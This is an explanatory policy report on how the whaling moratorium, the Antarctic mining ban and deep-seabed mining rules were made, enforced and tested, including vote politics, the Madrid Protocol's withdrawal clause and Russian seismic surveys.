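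In 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, Alexey Yablokov, a biologist and environmental adviser to President Yeltsin, revealed at a scientific conference that the official Soviet catch figures were false. Other Russian biologists, some of whom had sailed with the fleets and kept the real records, then helped to reconstruct the catches. Until then, the Commission's scientists had been estimating whale numbers partly from invented data.

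Most of this fraud happened before 1972, so it is weak evidence of how well states have obeyed the moratorium. But it explains why opponents of whaling later insisted on independent observers before they would discuss catch limits.

Norway later loosened its own monitoring. It replaced most of the inspectors on its whaling boats with a "blue box", which automatically recorded where a boat went and when it took a whale. The box recorded less than an inspector could see, so outsiders had less evidence for checking the official numbers. This doesn't mean that Norwegian whalers are hiding catches, and they have little reason to when so much of their quota goes unused.

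### The contest for votes

Any government can join the Commission, even one with no coast or history of whaling. The Commission had fewer than 20 members in the mid-1970s and nearly 40 by 1982. Many of the newcomers opposed whaling, including Seychelles, which proposed the moratorium. According to later press reports, campaigners paid some of these countries' membership fees and helped staff their delegations. The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, and two more votes against it would have defeated it.

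Japan began recruiting countries too. From the 1990s, small island states in the Caribbean and Pacific and several West African countries joined and mostly voted with it. Among landlocked members, Mongolia and Mali supported Japan, while Austria and Switzerland generally opposed it. In 2000 Dominica's environment minister resigned, saying his government had given in to Japanese pressure over a whale sanctuary. A senior Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, told Australian television in 2001 that aid was one of the tools Japan used to win support. The Japanese government denied buying votes.

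Miller and Dolšak (2007) and Strand and Tuman (2012) found that countries receiving Japanese aid were more likely to side with Japan in the Commission. This fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, because small states that depend on fishing have their own reasons to dislike foreign limits on catches, and Japan might give them aid anyway. In 2011 the Commission stopped governments from paying their fees in cash, after complaints that others were paying on their behalf.

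Japan's side won its best-known victory at the 2006 meeting in St Kitts and Nevis. Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* reported that members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration calling the moratorium "no longer necessary". The declaration had no legal effect, and changing the catch limits would have required 49 of the 65 votes cast. Britain and others responded by encouraging more anti-whaling countries to join, and regained their majority within a year.

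The three-fourths rule that made the moratorium difficult to adopt has since made it difficult to remove. The Commission now has 89 members, so 23 can block a change to the catch limits if every member votes. Japan would have to recruit dozens of allies to reach three-fourths, while its opponents only have to keep just over a quarter of the votes.

The three-fourths requirement restrains conservationists just as much. In 2024 a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell one vote short, according to Presseportal's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium* (2024). Neither side can pass much over the other's opposition, so existing rules stay in place.

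### A formula for limited whaling

The Revised Management Procedure, which the Scientific Committee developed after the moratorium, was meant to allow limited hunting without repeating old mistakes. The Commission's previous method required scientists to know how many whales a stock could lose each year without shrinking, and nobody could measure this reliably. The new procedure needs only past catches and estimates of current numbers from surveys. Its core is a simple rule:

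catch limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

Here P is the number of whales now, D is that number as a share of the population before whaling, and μ measures how fast the stock can grow. If D is 0.54 or less, the catch limit is zero. Suppose a stock has 100,000 whales, is at 80% of its original size and has a μ of 0.02. The limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.26 × 100,000, or 1,560 whales. If the same stock shrank by a quarter, to 75,000 whales or 60% of its original size, the limit would fall by more than four-fifths, to 270.

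Since nobody knows these values exactly, the procedure calculates the limit for a wide range of plausible ones. It gives more weight to those that fit the data, then picks a result slightly below the middle, so poor data usually lead to a smaller catch. If a government goes more than eight years without a new survey, the limit starts to fall towards zero. Scientists tested the procedure on simulated whale populations over a hundred years, including cases in which whalers had reported only half their past catches.

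The Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the procedure, but in 1993 the Commission declined to adopt it. The committee's British chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the procedure the next year. Long talks on inspection followed, in which members argued over who would pay for observers, whether to trace meat by its DNA, whether to restrict special permits, and whether completing the scheme would automatically lift the moratorium.

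Some of these demands were reasonable, given the Soviet record. But members disagreed mainly over whether to kill any whales, which the formula for safe catches could not resolve. Several governments opposed commercial whaling on principle and had no reason to complete a scheme meant to restart it.

### A temporary measure that became permanent

The whaling states complain that the Commission broke its side of the bargain. They took the moratorium's review clause to mean that whaling would resume if the science supported it. Scientists then found that some stocks were large. In 1990 the Scientific Committee estimated that the Antarctic had about 760,000 minke whales. Gronholt-Pedersen (2026) reported in *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* that the international list of threatened species classes fin whales as "vulnerable" worldwide but of "least concern" in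 the North Atlantic, where Iceland hunts them. Because healthy numbers have not reopened these hunts, the whaling states doubt that any evidence could.

Opponents reply that the clause required the Commission only to consider other limits, which it did. They also distrust the population estimates. In 2012 the Scientific Committee estimated about 515,000 Antarctic minke whales for a later set of surveys, well below its earlier number, and could not fully explain the difference. EIA argues that climate change and accidental capture in fishing gear are growing threats to whales. Many people think the pain harpooning causes is reason enough to keep the moratorium, however many whales there are.

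The opponents are right about the wording, but the whaling states can fairly complain about how the debate changed. The review clause was about the state of whale stocks, but governments such as Australia's and Britain's came to oppose commercial whaling of any stock, so no survey could then have satisfied them.

### The failed compromise of 2010

In April 2010 the Commission's chairman, Cristián Maquieira of Chile, and his deputy proposed a ten-year compromise. The moratorium would formally remain and no other country could start whaling, but Japan, Norway and Iceland could hunt within limits set by the Commission instead of setting their own quotas. They would also carry international observers, register the DNA of the whales they killed and stop exporting the meat.

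The plan would have let Japan take 410 whales a year in the Antarctic for five years and 205 a year for the next five. It would have limited Norway to 600 a year and Iceland to 160. The plan collapsed in closed meetings in Agadir, Morocco, that June. Australia and several Latin American countries wanted Antarctic whaling to end altogether, which Japan would not accept. Many campaigners also feared that if the Commission approved any commercial whaling, it would make the practice respectable again.

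Ten years of catch data now allow a rough check on who was right. The table compares the proposed limits with the number of whales killed, as listed by the International Whaling Commission.

| Hunt | Proposed ten-year limit | Killed over those ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Antarctic (2010/11–2019/20) | 3,075 | 2,131 |
| Norway (2011–20) | 6,000 | 5,396 |
| Iceland (2011–20) | 1,600 | 839 |

In all three hunts, whalers killed fewer whales without the deal than it would have allowed. The comparison leaves out Japan's hunt in the North Pacific, where the deal would have required deeper cuts. Opponents of the deal also could not have foreseen everything that kept the numbers down. Protesters' ships drove the Japanese fleet home early in 2011, the International Court of Justice stopped its Antarctic programme in 2014, and Icelandic whalers stayed in port for lack of buyers. The deal's failure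 also had a drawback that the table does not show, because the three countries never accepted the observers or gave up their right to set their own quotas.

### Why Japan left

At the September 2018 meeting in Brazil, Japan asked for catch limits on abundant stocks and a lower voting threshold. It lost by 41 votes to 27, a day after members adopted a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. When Japan announced its departure that December, it said supporters and opponents of whaling could no longer coexist in the Commission.

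This explains Japan's frustration, but Japan had been losing such votes for thirty years, so domestic politics and money probably influenced when it left. Whaling had influential supporters in the governing party, including Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, whose constituency contained the whaling port of Shimonoseki. Subsidies for research whaling cost around five billion yen a year, and the Antarctic factory ship was old. By leaving, Japan could give up the costly and unpopular Antarctic hunt while appearing to defend whaling at home.

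No other whaling country followed Japan out, although diplomats had often worried that an exit would wreck the moratorium. Japan's departure also left the side that wanted the moratorium lifted with one fewer vote.

### Whaling in 2025 and 2026

Japan's whaling industry seems to be planning for the long term, since a new factory ship, the Kangei Maru, began work in 2024. That year the fleet took 30 fin whales, about half its quota of 59, along with 175 Bryde's whales and 25 sei whales, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan. In the International Whaling Commission's *CO2489 Resolution 2024* (2024), members could only encourage all governments, including non-members, to submit their catch calculations for scientific review.

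Iceland is the most likely of the three to stop. Its remaining fin whaling company, Hvalur, did not hunt in 2024, when its licence came late, or in 2025, when it blamed poor prices in Japan. It resumed whaling in June 2026 and had killed 85 of its quota of 150 fin whales by mid-September.

That month Iceland's government promised to introduce a bill in February 2027 for a permanent ban. The government has a majority in parliament, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026), but similar efforts have failed before, most recently in 2023. In a poll reported in June 2026, 41% of Icelanders opposed whaling and about a third supported it. Hvalur's head, Kristján Loftsson, expects the industry to survive, but if it doesn't, Icelandic politics will have ended a hunt that was still lawful under the moratorium.

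Japan's former allies have continued its campaign in the Commission. At the Hobart meeting in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed the resolution on a path back to commercial whaling, with support from Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. Alberts reports that Grenada, which had not sponsored the text, withdrew it on the last day. The proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary failed again at the same meeting. Members agreed on measures against ships striking whales and a declaration to mark the Commission's eightieth anniversary.

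## What would it take to lift the Antarctic mining ban?

Japan left the whaling convention about six months after announcing that it would, without needing anyone's consent. A government that wanted to mine Antarctica lawfully would have to wait much longer. Until 2048, it would need every Consultative Party to agree to change the rule. After that, it could call a conference on its own. If at least 20 of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 voted there to allow mining, the government could eventually leave the agreement, even if other states kept the ban in force. The United States refused to sign without this exit provision.

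### Territory without an agreed owner

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap. The other five countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, including the United States and the Soviet Union, recognised none of the claims. Article IV of the treaty leaves the dispute unresolved. Each side keeps its legal position, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force.

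Scientists can work under this arrangement because they can run a research station without settling who owns the land. But a mining company is unlikely to invest in a deposit unless some government can give it an exclusive right to dig there. If Chile licensed an oil well in an area that Argentina and Britain also claim, both would consider the oil theirs, and the United States would deny that Chile had any right to issue the license.

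The 1959 Antarctic Treaty has no rules on minerals. The Consultative Parties first discussed them in 1972, agreed in 1977 to hold off on mining temporarily, and began negotiating a mining treaty in 1982. Nobody knew whether mining there would ever be profitable, but the parties wanted rules in place before a valuable discovery could start a dispute.

### The 1988 minerals convention

In Wellington in June 1988, after six years of talks, 33 states concluded the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (the minerals convention). *Death of a Treaty* (Waller, 1989) explains how it would have worked.

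Prospecting, or looking for promising areas, needed no permission. A state only had to give nine months' notice and describe its methods and their likely environmental effects. Exploration, which included drilling to measure a deposit, needed two approvals. A commission made up mainly of the Consultative Parties had to agree by consensus to open an area, and a committee then had to approve a detailed plan for it. The committee had ten permanent members, four with territorial claims and six without, and approval took a two-thirds majority that included more than half of each group. If only those ten voted, a plan needed seven votes, and any two of the four claimant states could block it.

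This voting rule avoided the dispute over territory by giving the claimant states as a group a say over mining without requiring the other states to recognize any of their claims. The 33 states also agreed to allow no mineral activity until the convention took effect.

### Two oil spills and two refusals

The convention needed 16 ratifications to take effect, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven claimant states. Any of those nine could therefore block it by not ratifying.

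In January 1989 the *Bahía Paraíso*, an Argentine supply ship, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked diesel near an American research station. Two months later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 40 million litres of crude oil in Alaska. The accidents showed what oil could do to a remote, cold coast, though neither ship was involved in Antarctic mining. In May Reuters ran the headline "Exxon Disaster Jeopardizes Antarctic Minerals Convention".

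France had withdrawn its support in April. Its prime minister, Michel Rocard, complained that the convention only pretended to control mining strictly, though he then wanted to improve it, not abandon it. On 22 May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign. In August Rocard and Hawke jointly declared mining incompatible with protecting the Antarctic environment.

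Waller thought that growing concern for the Antarctic environment was the main reason the convention failed, and the spills fit that explanation. But Greenpeace had already campaigned for years to make Antarctica a "world park", and the French explorer Jacques-Yves Cousteau's foundation had gathered a million signatures against the convention. The French government hoped its refusal would placate the environmental lobby.

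The refusals were risky. Hawke's foreign and environment ministers had supported the convention because they saw no other protection against unregulated mining. Chris Beeby, the New Zealand official who had chaired the talks, warned that Australia was endangering the existing halt on mining for an "unachievable utopia". He thought the convention already amounted to a "total and timeless prohibition", since no area could open to mining until every government agreed.

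Beeby was right that one determined government could have kept the whole continent closed to drilling. But anyone could have prospected, and the convention would have created a permanent organisation to handle mining applications. After a big discovery, a government opposed to mining would have had to defend its veto each time somebody applied. Under a ban, governments that want to mine have to get the rule changed first.

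### American objections to a permanent ban

When the Consultative Parties met in Paris in October 1989, Britain and the United States opposed the world park, but the parties agreed to hold special talks on protecting the Antarctic environment. The talks began in Chile in November 1990 and moved to Madrid the next year. Britain dropped its opposition and proposed a moratorium on mining as a compromise.

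By June 1991 a text was ready. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica* reported that the other 25 voting members were prepared to sign it, but the United States asked for more time. The British minister Tristan Garel-Jones told Parliament that month that the disagreement was over how governments could later amend the ban (Hansard, 1991). The chief American delegate, Curtis Bohlen, objected to a permanent prohibition on principle. "We should not foreclose the right of future generations to make decisions," he told the New York Times (quoted in Daily Maverick's *Antarctica Day 2024*, 2024).

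On 3 July President Bush announced that the United States would sign after all, explaining that a revised procedure for lifting the ban met American concerns (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). A House of Representatives committee stated more specifically the next year that the United States had "insisted upon the withdrawal clause as a condition of signing".

The Consultative Parties adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, known as the Madrid Protocol, on 4 October 1991. All 26 of them had to ratify it before it could take effect, so any one could have blocked it, much as Australia and France had blocked the minerals convention. None did, but ratification took more than six years. The United States did not pass the implementing law it needed until October 1996 (Clinton 1996, signing statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).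 The Protocol entered into force on 14 January 1998.

### What Article 7 prohibits

Article 7 of the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) sets out the ban in one sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

The ban covers mining and also the prospecting that the minerals convention would have allowed, whether or not the activity harms the environment. It applies everywhere south of 60 degrees south, including a great deal of sea.

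Without the exemption for research, geologists could hardly study Antarctica. But the Protocol defines neither "mineral resources" nor "scientific research". A ship that maps the rock under the seabed with sound waves may collect much the same data whether its crew is studying the continent's history or looking for oil. Russia relies on the exemption for its surveys. The minerals convention had treated prospecting as a separate activity, so governments would at least have had to announce it.

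Article 7 does not let each government decide for itself what counts as research, which Japan claimed the whaling convention did. If two parties disagree about what counts and have not settled on a way to resolve the dispute within twelve months, either can take it to binding arbitration, or to the International Court of Justice if both have chosen that court. The whaling convention has no such procedure.

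States also cannot exempt themselves from the mining ban in the ways Norway and Iceland did from the whaling moratorium. The Protocol has no procedure for objecting to the ban, and Article 24 forbids reservations.

### How Article 25 lets parties change the ban

The Consultative Parties can amend the Protocol at any time, including after 2048, if they agree unanimously and then all ratify the amendment. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024) puts the number of Consultative Parties at 29.

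From January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol entered into force, any single Consultative Party may also request a conference to review it, and the others cannot refuse. If no party requests one, no conference takes place.

To adopt an amendment, the conference needs a majority of the parties to the Protocol, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. The Protocol had 42 parties in May 2025, according to the Centre for International Law, so an amendment would need at least 22 votes, including at least 20 from the original 26. (The Australian Antarctic Program describes the first requirement as a majority of the Consultative Parties, but the Protocol uses "Parties" for every state it binds.) An original state that abstains or doesn't attend makes the 20 votes harder to reach, whereas abstentions don't count in the whaling commission.

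An adopted amendment enters into force only after three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties ratify it, including all 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. With 29 Consultative Parties, three-quarters is 22, so ratification by all 26 would already meet the three-quarters requirement. That requirement would matter only if the number of Consultative Parties grew to 35 or more. In effect, each of the 26 has a veto over lifting the ban, while states that became Consultative Parties later do not.

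Article 25 also restricts what can replace the ban. The ban continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Any amendment to Article 7 that a review conference considers must include such a regime, which must fully protect the legal positions of the states that claim territory and of those that reject the claims. Delegates would therefore have to write something like the 1988 minerals convention, which Australia and France did not ratify, and persuade both countries to ratify the new version.

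### Does the ban expire in 2048?

The ban has no expiry date, but newspapers were calling it a fifty-year ban as early as 1991, and the mistake has been hard to correct. *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), from ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups, attributes the mistake largely to confusion over the review clause and to fear that greed will win in the end. When Bush sent the Protocol to the Senate, he accurately described it as an "indefinite ban" that the Consultative Parties could amend only by unanimous agreement for at least fifty years (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992).

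At their 2016 meeting in Santiago, the Consultative Parties noted a widespread but mistaken belief that the ban had an expiry date and resolved to keep it "as a matter of highest priority", according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). MercoPress (2016) reported that the United States had initiated the resolution. The United States also led a second resolution, in Helsinki in 2023, which stated that the ban does not expire in 2048 or any other year. Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties sponsored the paper behind it, and all of them supported the result. The United States had once held up the Protocol to get a way out of the ban, so its role in these resolutions is good evidence that its policy had changed. But the resolutions did not change Article 25, and a later government could reverse that policy.

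It is also a mistake to think that nothing important changes in 2048. Some commentators maintain that lifting the ban will still require consensus, which is nearly true, since all 26 of the original states must ratify. But until 2048 any Consultative Party that refuses to change the ban also keeps everyone else bound by it. After 2048 a single refusal can keep the ban in force without necessarily keeping the others in the Protocol. (Anyone who writes a review date into an AI pause will have to decide whether a failed review should free the parties in this way.)

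### The withdrawal clause, with dates

The Protocol has only one withdrawal clause, Article 25(5)(b). If an amendment to the ban has not entered into force within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. To withdraw at any other time without the consent of all the other parties, a state would have to rely on the general law of treaties. It could hardly show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal in other ways, because they wrote such a specific clause.

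Suppose a government wants to leave as early as it can, and enough others share its interest in mining to vote for an amendment.

| Date | What happens | Votes or ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2048 | One Consultative Party asks for a review conference | Its own request is enough |
| 1 December 2048 | The conference adopts an amendment that replaces the ban with a mining regime | 22 of 42 parties, including 20 of the original 26 |
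| 1 December 2051 | Three years have passed, and the amendment is not in force | 20 of the original 26 have ratified; it needs all 26 |
| 2 December 2051 | The government gives notice of withdrawal | No vote |
| 2 December 2053 | The government is out, and the ban no longer binds it | No vote |

The two waiting periods alone add up to five years, so no country could use the clause to leave before January 2053. Allowing eleven months between request and adoption is optimistic, because the amendment has to contain a complete mining regime and the last one took six years to negotiate. If this one also took six years and drafting didn't start until 2048, a country couldn't leave until about 2059.

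Seven of the 26 original states can keep every party in the Protocol by withholding support for an amendment at the conference. With only 19 of the 26 in favor, the amendment would fail even if all 16 other parties voted for it, giving it 35 votes out of 42. Unless an amendment is adopted, the three-year period never starts, so no party can leave. The seven countries with territorial claims are all among the original 26, so they could block an amendment on their own if they voted together.

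But once 20 of the original states have voted yes, the other six lose that power. They can refuse to ratify and stay under the ban themselves, but they can't stop other parties from leaving after three years.

The three-year deadline is also short. The Madrid Protocol took more than six years to enter into force, even though every government supported it. An amendment that all 26 supported could easily miss the deadline because parliaments were slow to ratify it, and Article 25 sets no end date for the right to withdraw. A government also does not have to ratify the amendment to use that right. It could vote for strict mining rules to get the amendment adopted, fail to ratify them, and leave three years later, free of both the rules and the ban.

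### What the clause protects and what it risks

The best argument for the clause is that it brought in the United States, without which the Protocol could not have entered into force. Bush agreed to sign only after the other governments offered him a revised text. The United States might eventually have given way without one, since it was isolated and its allies were pressing it to sign.

The clause also makes leaving slow and public. Other governments would have at least five years to bargain with a state that wanted to leave, whereas members of the whaling commission had only six months after Japan's announcement. A state with no lawful exit might break the rule instead. Bohlen's point about future generations was also reasonable, because nobody in 1991 could know which minerals the world would need in the 2050s.

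It also limits the power of a lone holdout. Suppose 25 of the original 26 states wanted carefully regulated mining and one refused to ratify. The holdout would have to weigh its dislike of mining against the chance that some of the others would leave and mine without the rules they had just agreed. This may be fair to the 25, but it makes each original state's veto weaker than the ratification rule suggests.

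Withdrawal is dangerous because the departing state would escape the whole Protocol, including the duty to assess environmental damage in advance, the rules on waste and the compulsory settlement of disputes. The Antarctic Treaty would still apply to it, but that treaty has no rules on mining. The old quarrel over who owns the land would return, this time with a company ready to drill. Supporters of the minerals convention spent six years trying to prevent this, and its opponents did not want it either.

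The 20-vote requirement protects strongly against that outcome, but the three-year deadline adds little protection. A ten-year limit would have allowed enough time for ratification and still given the United States the right to withdraw.

In a 2022 paper that Daily Maverick describes, Alan Hemmings, a member of New Zealand's delegation to the 1990 talks, and Patrick Flamm, a peace researcher, argue that the possibility of a review is already doing damage. They think it leaves a "twinkling green light" for mining that influences what governments do now. That influence is hard to test, since a government interested in Antarctic oil might look for it even if the Protocol had no review clause. They propose that the Consultative Parties adopt a separate, binding commitment never to extract oil or gas in Antarctica because, they reason, an industry is easiest to give up before it exists. ASOC submitted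 a shorter version of the paper to the 2022 treaty meeting in Berlin but did not introduce it, so delegates never discussed it. All 29 Consultative Parties would have to agree to the commitment, including any that want to keep the option of mining open.

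## Has the Antarctic mining ban been tested?

No company has tried to mine Antarctica since the ban took effect in 1998, and no government has formally proposed lifting it. This may be because the ban is so hard to change, or because nobody could yet mine there at a profit, in which case the ban has had little to restrain. The past 28 years fit both explanations equally well, but the two imply different outcomes if prices rise. Some evidence on what would happen then comes from Russia's oil and gas surveys and from the deep seabed, where companies have begun asking to mine.

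### What Antarctic minerals might be worth

Ice covers about 98% of Antarctica, to an average depth of around two kilometres, so geologists know most of the rock only indirectly. Where mountains rise above the ice, Russian teams have looked for gold, diamonds, copper, nickel, coal, iron ore and uranium, according to Daily Maverick (2023). Even a rich deposit would be expensive to mine, because the mine would need its own port, power station and housing, and ships can reach much of the coast for only a few months a year. Buyers can also get all of these minerals from places where mining is easier.

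Offshore oil and gas are more likely to attract companies, but nobody has shown that Antarctica has them in commercial amounts. S&P Global (2020) reported that a handful of shallow boreholes and a lot of seismic work had officially produced no strong signs of major oil potential. In 1992 John Kingston of the US Geological Survey estimated that companies could recover about 19 billion barrels of oil under normal conditions. Because Antarctica is so remote and icy, he thought a commercial field would need at least 500 million barrels. He estimated that fields of that size would probably hold only 6 billion barrels in total, which the world now uses in about two months.

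The press has circulated a far larger number. In February 2020 Rosgeo, Russia's state-owned mineral exploration company, estimated the "potential hydrocarbon resources" of the basins it had surveyed at 70 billion tonnes, or about 511 billion barrels. Brussels Signal's *Russian exploration vessels discover the world's largest oil reserves in Antarctica* (2024) compared this with Venezuela's proven reserves of 303 billion barrels, the largest of any country. But proven reserves are oil that companies have drilled into and expect to sell at a profit, whereas Rosgeo was estimating what might lie in rock that nobody has drilled. The Wilson Center's *Antarctic Diplomacy* also points out that the figure was already four years old, not a new discovery.

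If oil prices rose enough to make an Antarctic field profitable, the outcome would depend on why the ban holds. If it holds because it is hard to change, there would still be no drilling, and governments that wanted to drill would have to campaign openly for a review after 2048. If it holds because mining is unprofitable, the ban would come under pressure sooner. Governments would survey more under the research exemption and look for looser interpretations of the rule, and a company might set up in a country outside the Protocol.

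The price of oil rose from under $15 a barrel in 1998 to over $140 in 2008, and no government tried to lift the ban. This is slight evidence that the ban has prevented mining, but Antarctic oil may have been unprofitable even at $140. The two explanations are hard to separate because the ban discourages the test drilling that would show what is there.

### Are the Russian surveys science or prospecting?

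The Polar Marine Geosurvey Expedition, a Rosgeo subsidiary based in Saint Petersburg, does most of the surveys. Its main ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, sails from Cape Town and fires airguns whose echoes show the layers of rock under the seabed. Daily Maverick (2024) found that Rosgeo never stopped surveying after the ban took effect, and that it has surveyed the Weddell Sea in six seasons since 2011. Daily Maverick's *Battleground Antarctica* reports that in early 2020 the ship covered nearly 4,500 kilometres in two months in the Riiser-Larsen Sea, off East Antarctica. Russia's polar institute reported further surveys in the 2021/22 season, on land and from a second ship, according to PBS's *'Gentleman's Agreement'* (2022).

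Rosgeo says the surveys are purely scientific and would be of no practical use after 2048. The claim has some merit, because Russian scientists have used the data to study how the Earth's plates move, and other countries also run seismic surveys in Antarctica.

But Russian organisations have described other aims. Rosgeo said in its 2020 document that it wanted to "assess the oil-and-gas bearing prospects of the Antarctic Shelf". The survey expedition's goals up to at least 2030 include identifying the Southern Ocean's "mineral raw material potential", according to Daily Maverick (2025). Klaus Dodds, a professor of geopolitics at Royal Holloway in London, told *The Telegraph* that the surveys were a precursor to extracting resources.

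The abandoned 1988 minerals convention defined prospecting as identifying areas of mineral potential "for possible exploration and development". The 2020 survey fits the first part of that definition well. The second part depends on Russia's intentions, which seismic data can't show, and the definition never became law. But the surveys were probably at least partly prospecting, because a team interested only in plate movements would have no need to publish an estimate of how much oil there is.

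Other governments have done little about the surveys. When the Consultative Parties met in Helsinki in 2023, none publicly acknowledged that anyone might be prospecting, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctica's mining ban may face meltdown, but let's pretend everything's chill*. A British parliamentary committee questioned three ministers about the surveys in an inquiry that drew wide press coverage in 2024, but the British and Russian governments both played down the fears. Daily Maverick reported in October 2025 that Britain had taken a firmer line and planned to include action against mining in its first Antarctic strategy.

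Russia has tested the ban on prospecting for more than two decades, and the other parties have mostly allowed it, though nobody has tested the ban on drilling. No government appears to have used the Protocol's compulsory dispute procedure, which could settle where research ends and prospecting begins.

Some governments have also said they may want the minerals one day. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016) noted that Russia, China and Belarus had publicly stated a "future" interest in Antarctic resources. These statements break no rule, but Russia and China were Consultative Parties in 1991, so their votes would count towards the 20 that a review conference needs to lift the ban.

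### What inspectors can see

Under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, any Consultative Party may send its own nationals to inspect any station in Antarctica at any time. The Madrid Protocol extended these inspections to its environmental rules. The inspected country can comment on the report before the parties discuss it at their annual meeting. This system is much stronger than the Soviet whaling arrangement, in which inspectors worked for the government whose ships they were checking.

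But the treaty doesn't require a minimum number of inspections. Each happens only if a government is willing to pay for the expedition, so a remote station can go years without one. In the most recent round that the parties have discussed, in January 2026, American observers inspected sites that included Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

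Inspectors would easily notice a working mine, because it needs heavy machinery and ships to carry the ore away. They are much less likely to detect prospecting at sea. The treaty opens ships to inspection only where they load or unload cargo or people in Antarctica, so inspectors have no right to board the *Karpinsky* while it is surveying. Even if they did board, they would find equipment that could be used for either research or prospecting.

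Governments must also tell one another about their expeditions in advance. They seem to do this unevenly, since the parties adopted a resolution in May 2026 urging one another to "redouble efforts" to use the shared reporting system.

### Reaffirmations and the 2026 deadlock

The 2016 and 2023 resolutions supporting the ban passed by consensus, so Russia or China could have blocked either one, but neither did. But the 2023 resolution repeats the research exemption that Russia relies on, as its title in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Final Report* (2023) shows. The American paper that led to it did not mention that anyone might be prospecting.

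Neither resolution is binding, and a government gives up little by supporting them while mining is unprofitable. A government that hoped to drill in the 2060s would have had no reason to start a quarrel in 2023. The votes are good evidence that nobody wants to oppose the ban openly now, but weak evidence of what governments would do after a big discovery.

The latest consultative meeting, in Hiroshima in May 2026, was less harmonious. The host's communiqué records that the parties reaffirmed the treaty's principles of peaceful use and scientific cooperation, but it does not mention minerals. An overwhelming majority wanted to give the emperor penguin special protection, but the meeting settled for weaker steps. The parties also failed to agree on requests from Canada, Belarus and Türkiye to become Consultative Parties.

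A country seeking consultative status must show substantial scientific research in Antarctica, join the Protocol and win the consent of every existing Consultative Party. The Chilean law professor Ferrada (2026) explains in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* that the last condition has made admission political. Belarus applied in 2019, but its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine made agreement unlikely because Ukraine is a Consultative Party. Canada applied in 2021, and its request became tied to Belarus's. Russia and China questioned whether Canada did enough research, and in Hiroshima Russia pointed to Canada's lack of a dedicated Antarctic base. The parties expect to consider both requests again in 2027.

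In the short run this deadlock protects the ban, because governments that cannot agree to admit Canada are unlikely to agree unanimously on how to divide oil fields. But Russia could use the same consensus rule to block a definition of prospecting or a permanent commitment against drilling. Even agreed reforms move slowly. The annex on liability for environmental emergencies that the parties adopted in 2005 still has not entered into force.

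### Deep-seabed mining, where companies did arrive

Deep-sea mining offers a rough idea of what could happen in Antarctica if its minerals became valuable. Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized lumps of rock on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The richest known area is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii. Companies have studied it since the 1960s, but for decades metal prices were too low to justify mining. Demand for battery metals has made the nodules more attractive.

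Most of this seabed lies outside any country's waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats its minerals as the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority, which the convention set up, decides who may explore or mine. The Authority has been issuing exploration contracts for 25 years. It has been negotiating rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its own deadlines.

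A clause in a 1994 agreement was meant to prevent endless delay. If a member state says one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Authority's council has two years to finish the rules. If it misses the deadline and the company applies, the council must still consider the application, but governments disagree about whether it could refuse. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, triggered the clause in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in the summer of 2023 with no rules in place, as the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* recounts. By October 2026, there were still no rules, and no company had applied to the Authority to mine.

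Meanwhile, opposition has grown. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). These calls are not binding, but the council has to adopt mining rules by consensus, so any member that wants a pause can prolong the delay by withholding its agreement. Some Pacific states are courting mining companies, while others are calling for a halt. Arab News' *Greenland takes a step toward banning deep-sea mining* (2026) reported that Greenland's parliament asked in October for a law against deep-sea mining that would last until the end of 2029.

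The United States never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 US law. The Metals Company's US subsidiary then applied to NOAA, the US ocean agency, for much of the seabed that its sister companies were exploring under contracts with the International Seabed Authority. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. Many members of the Authority say mining without its approval would break international law.

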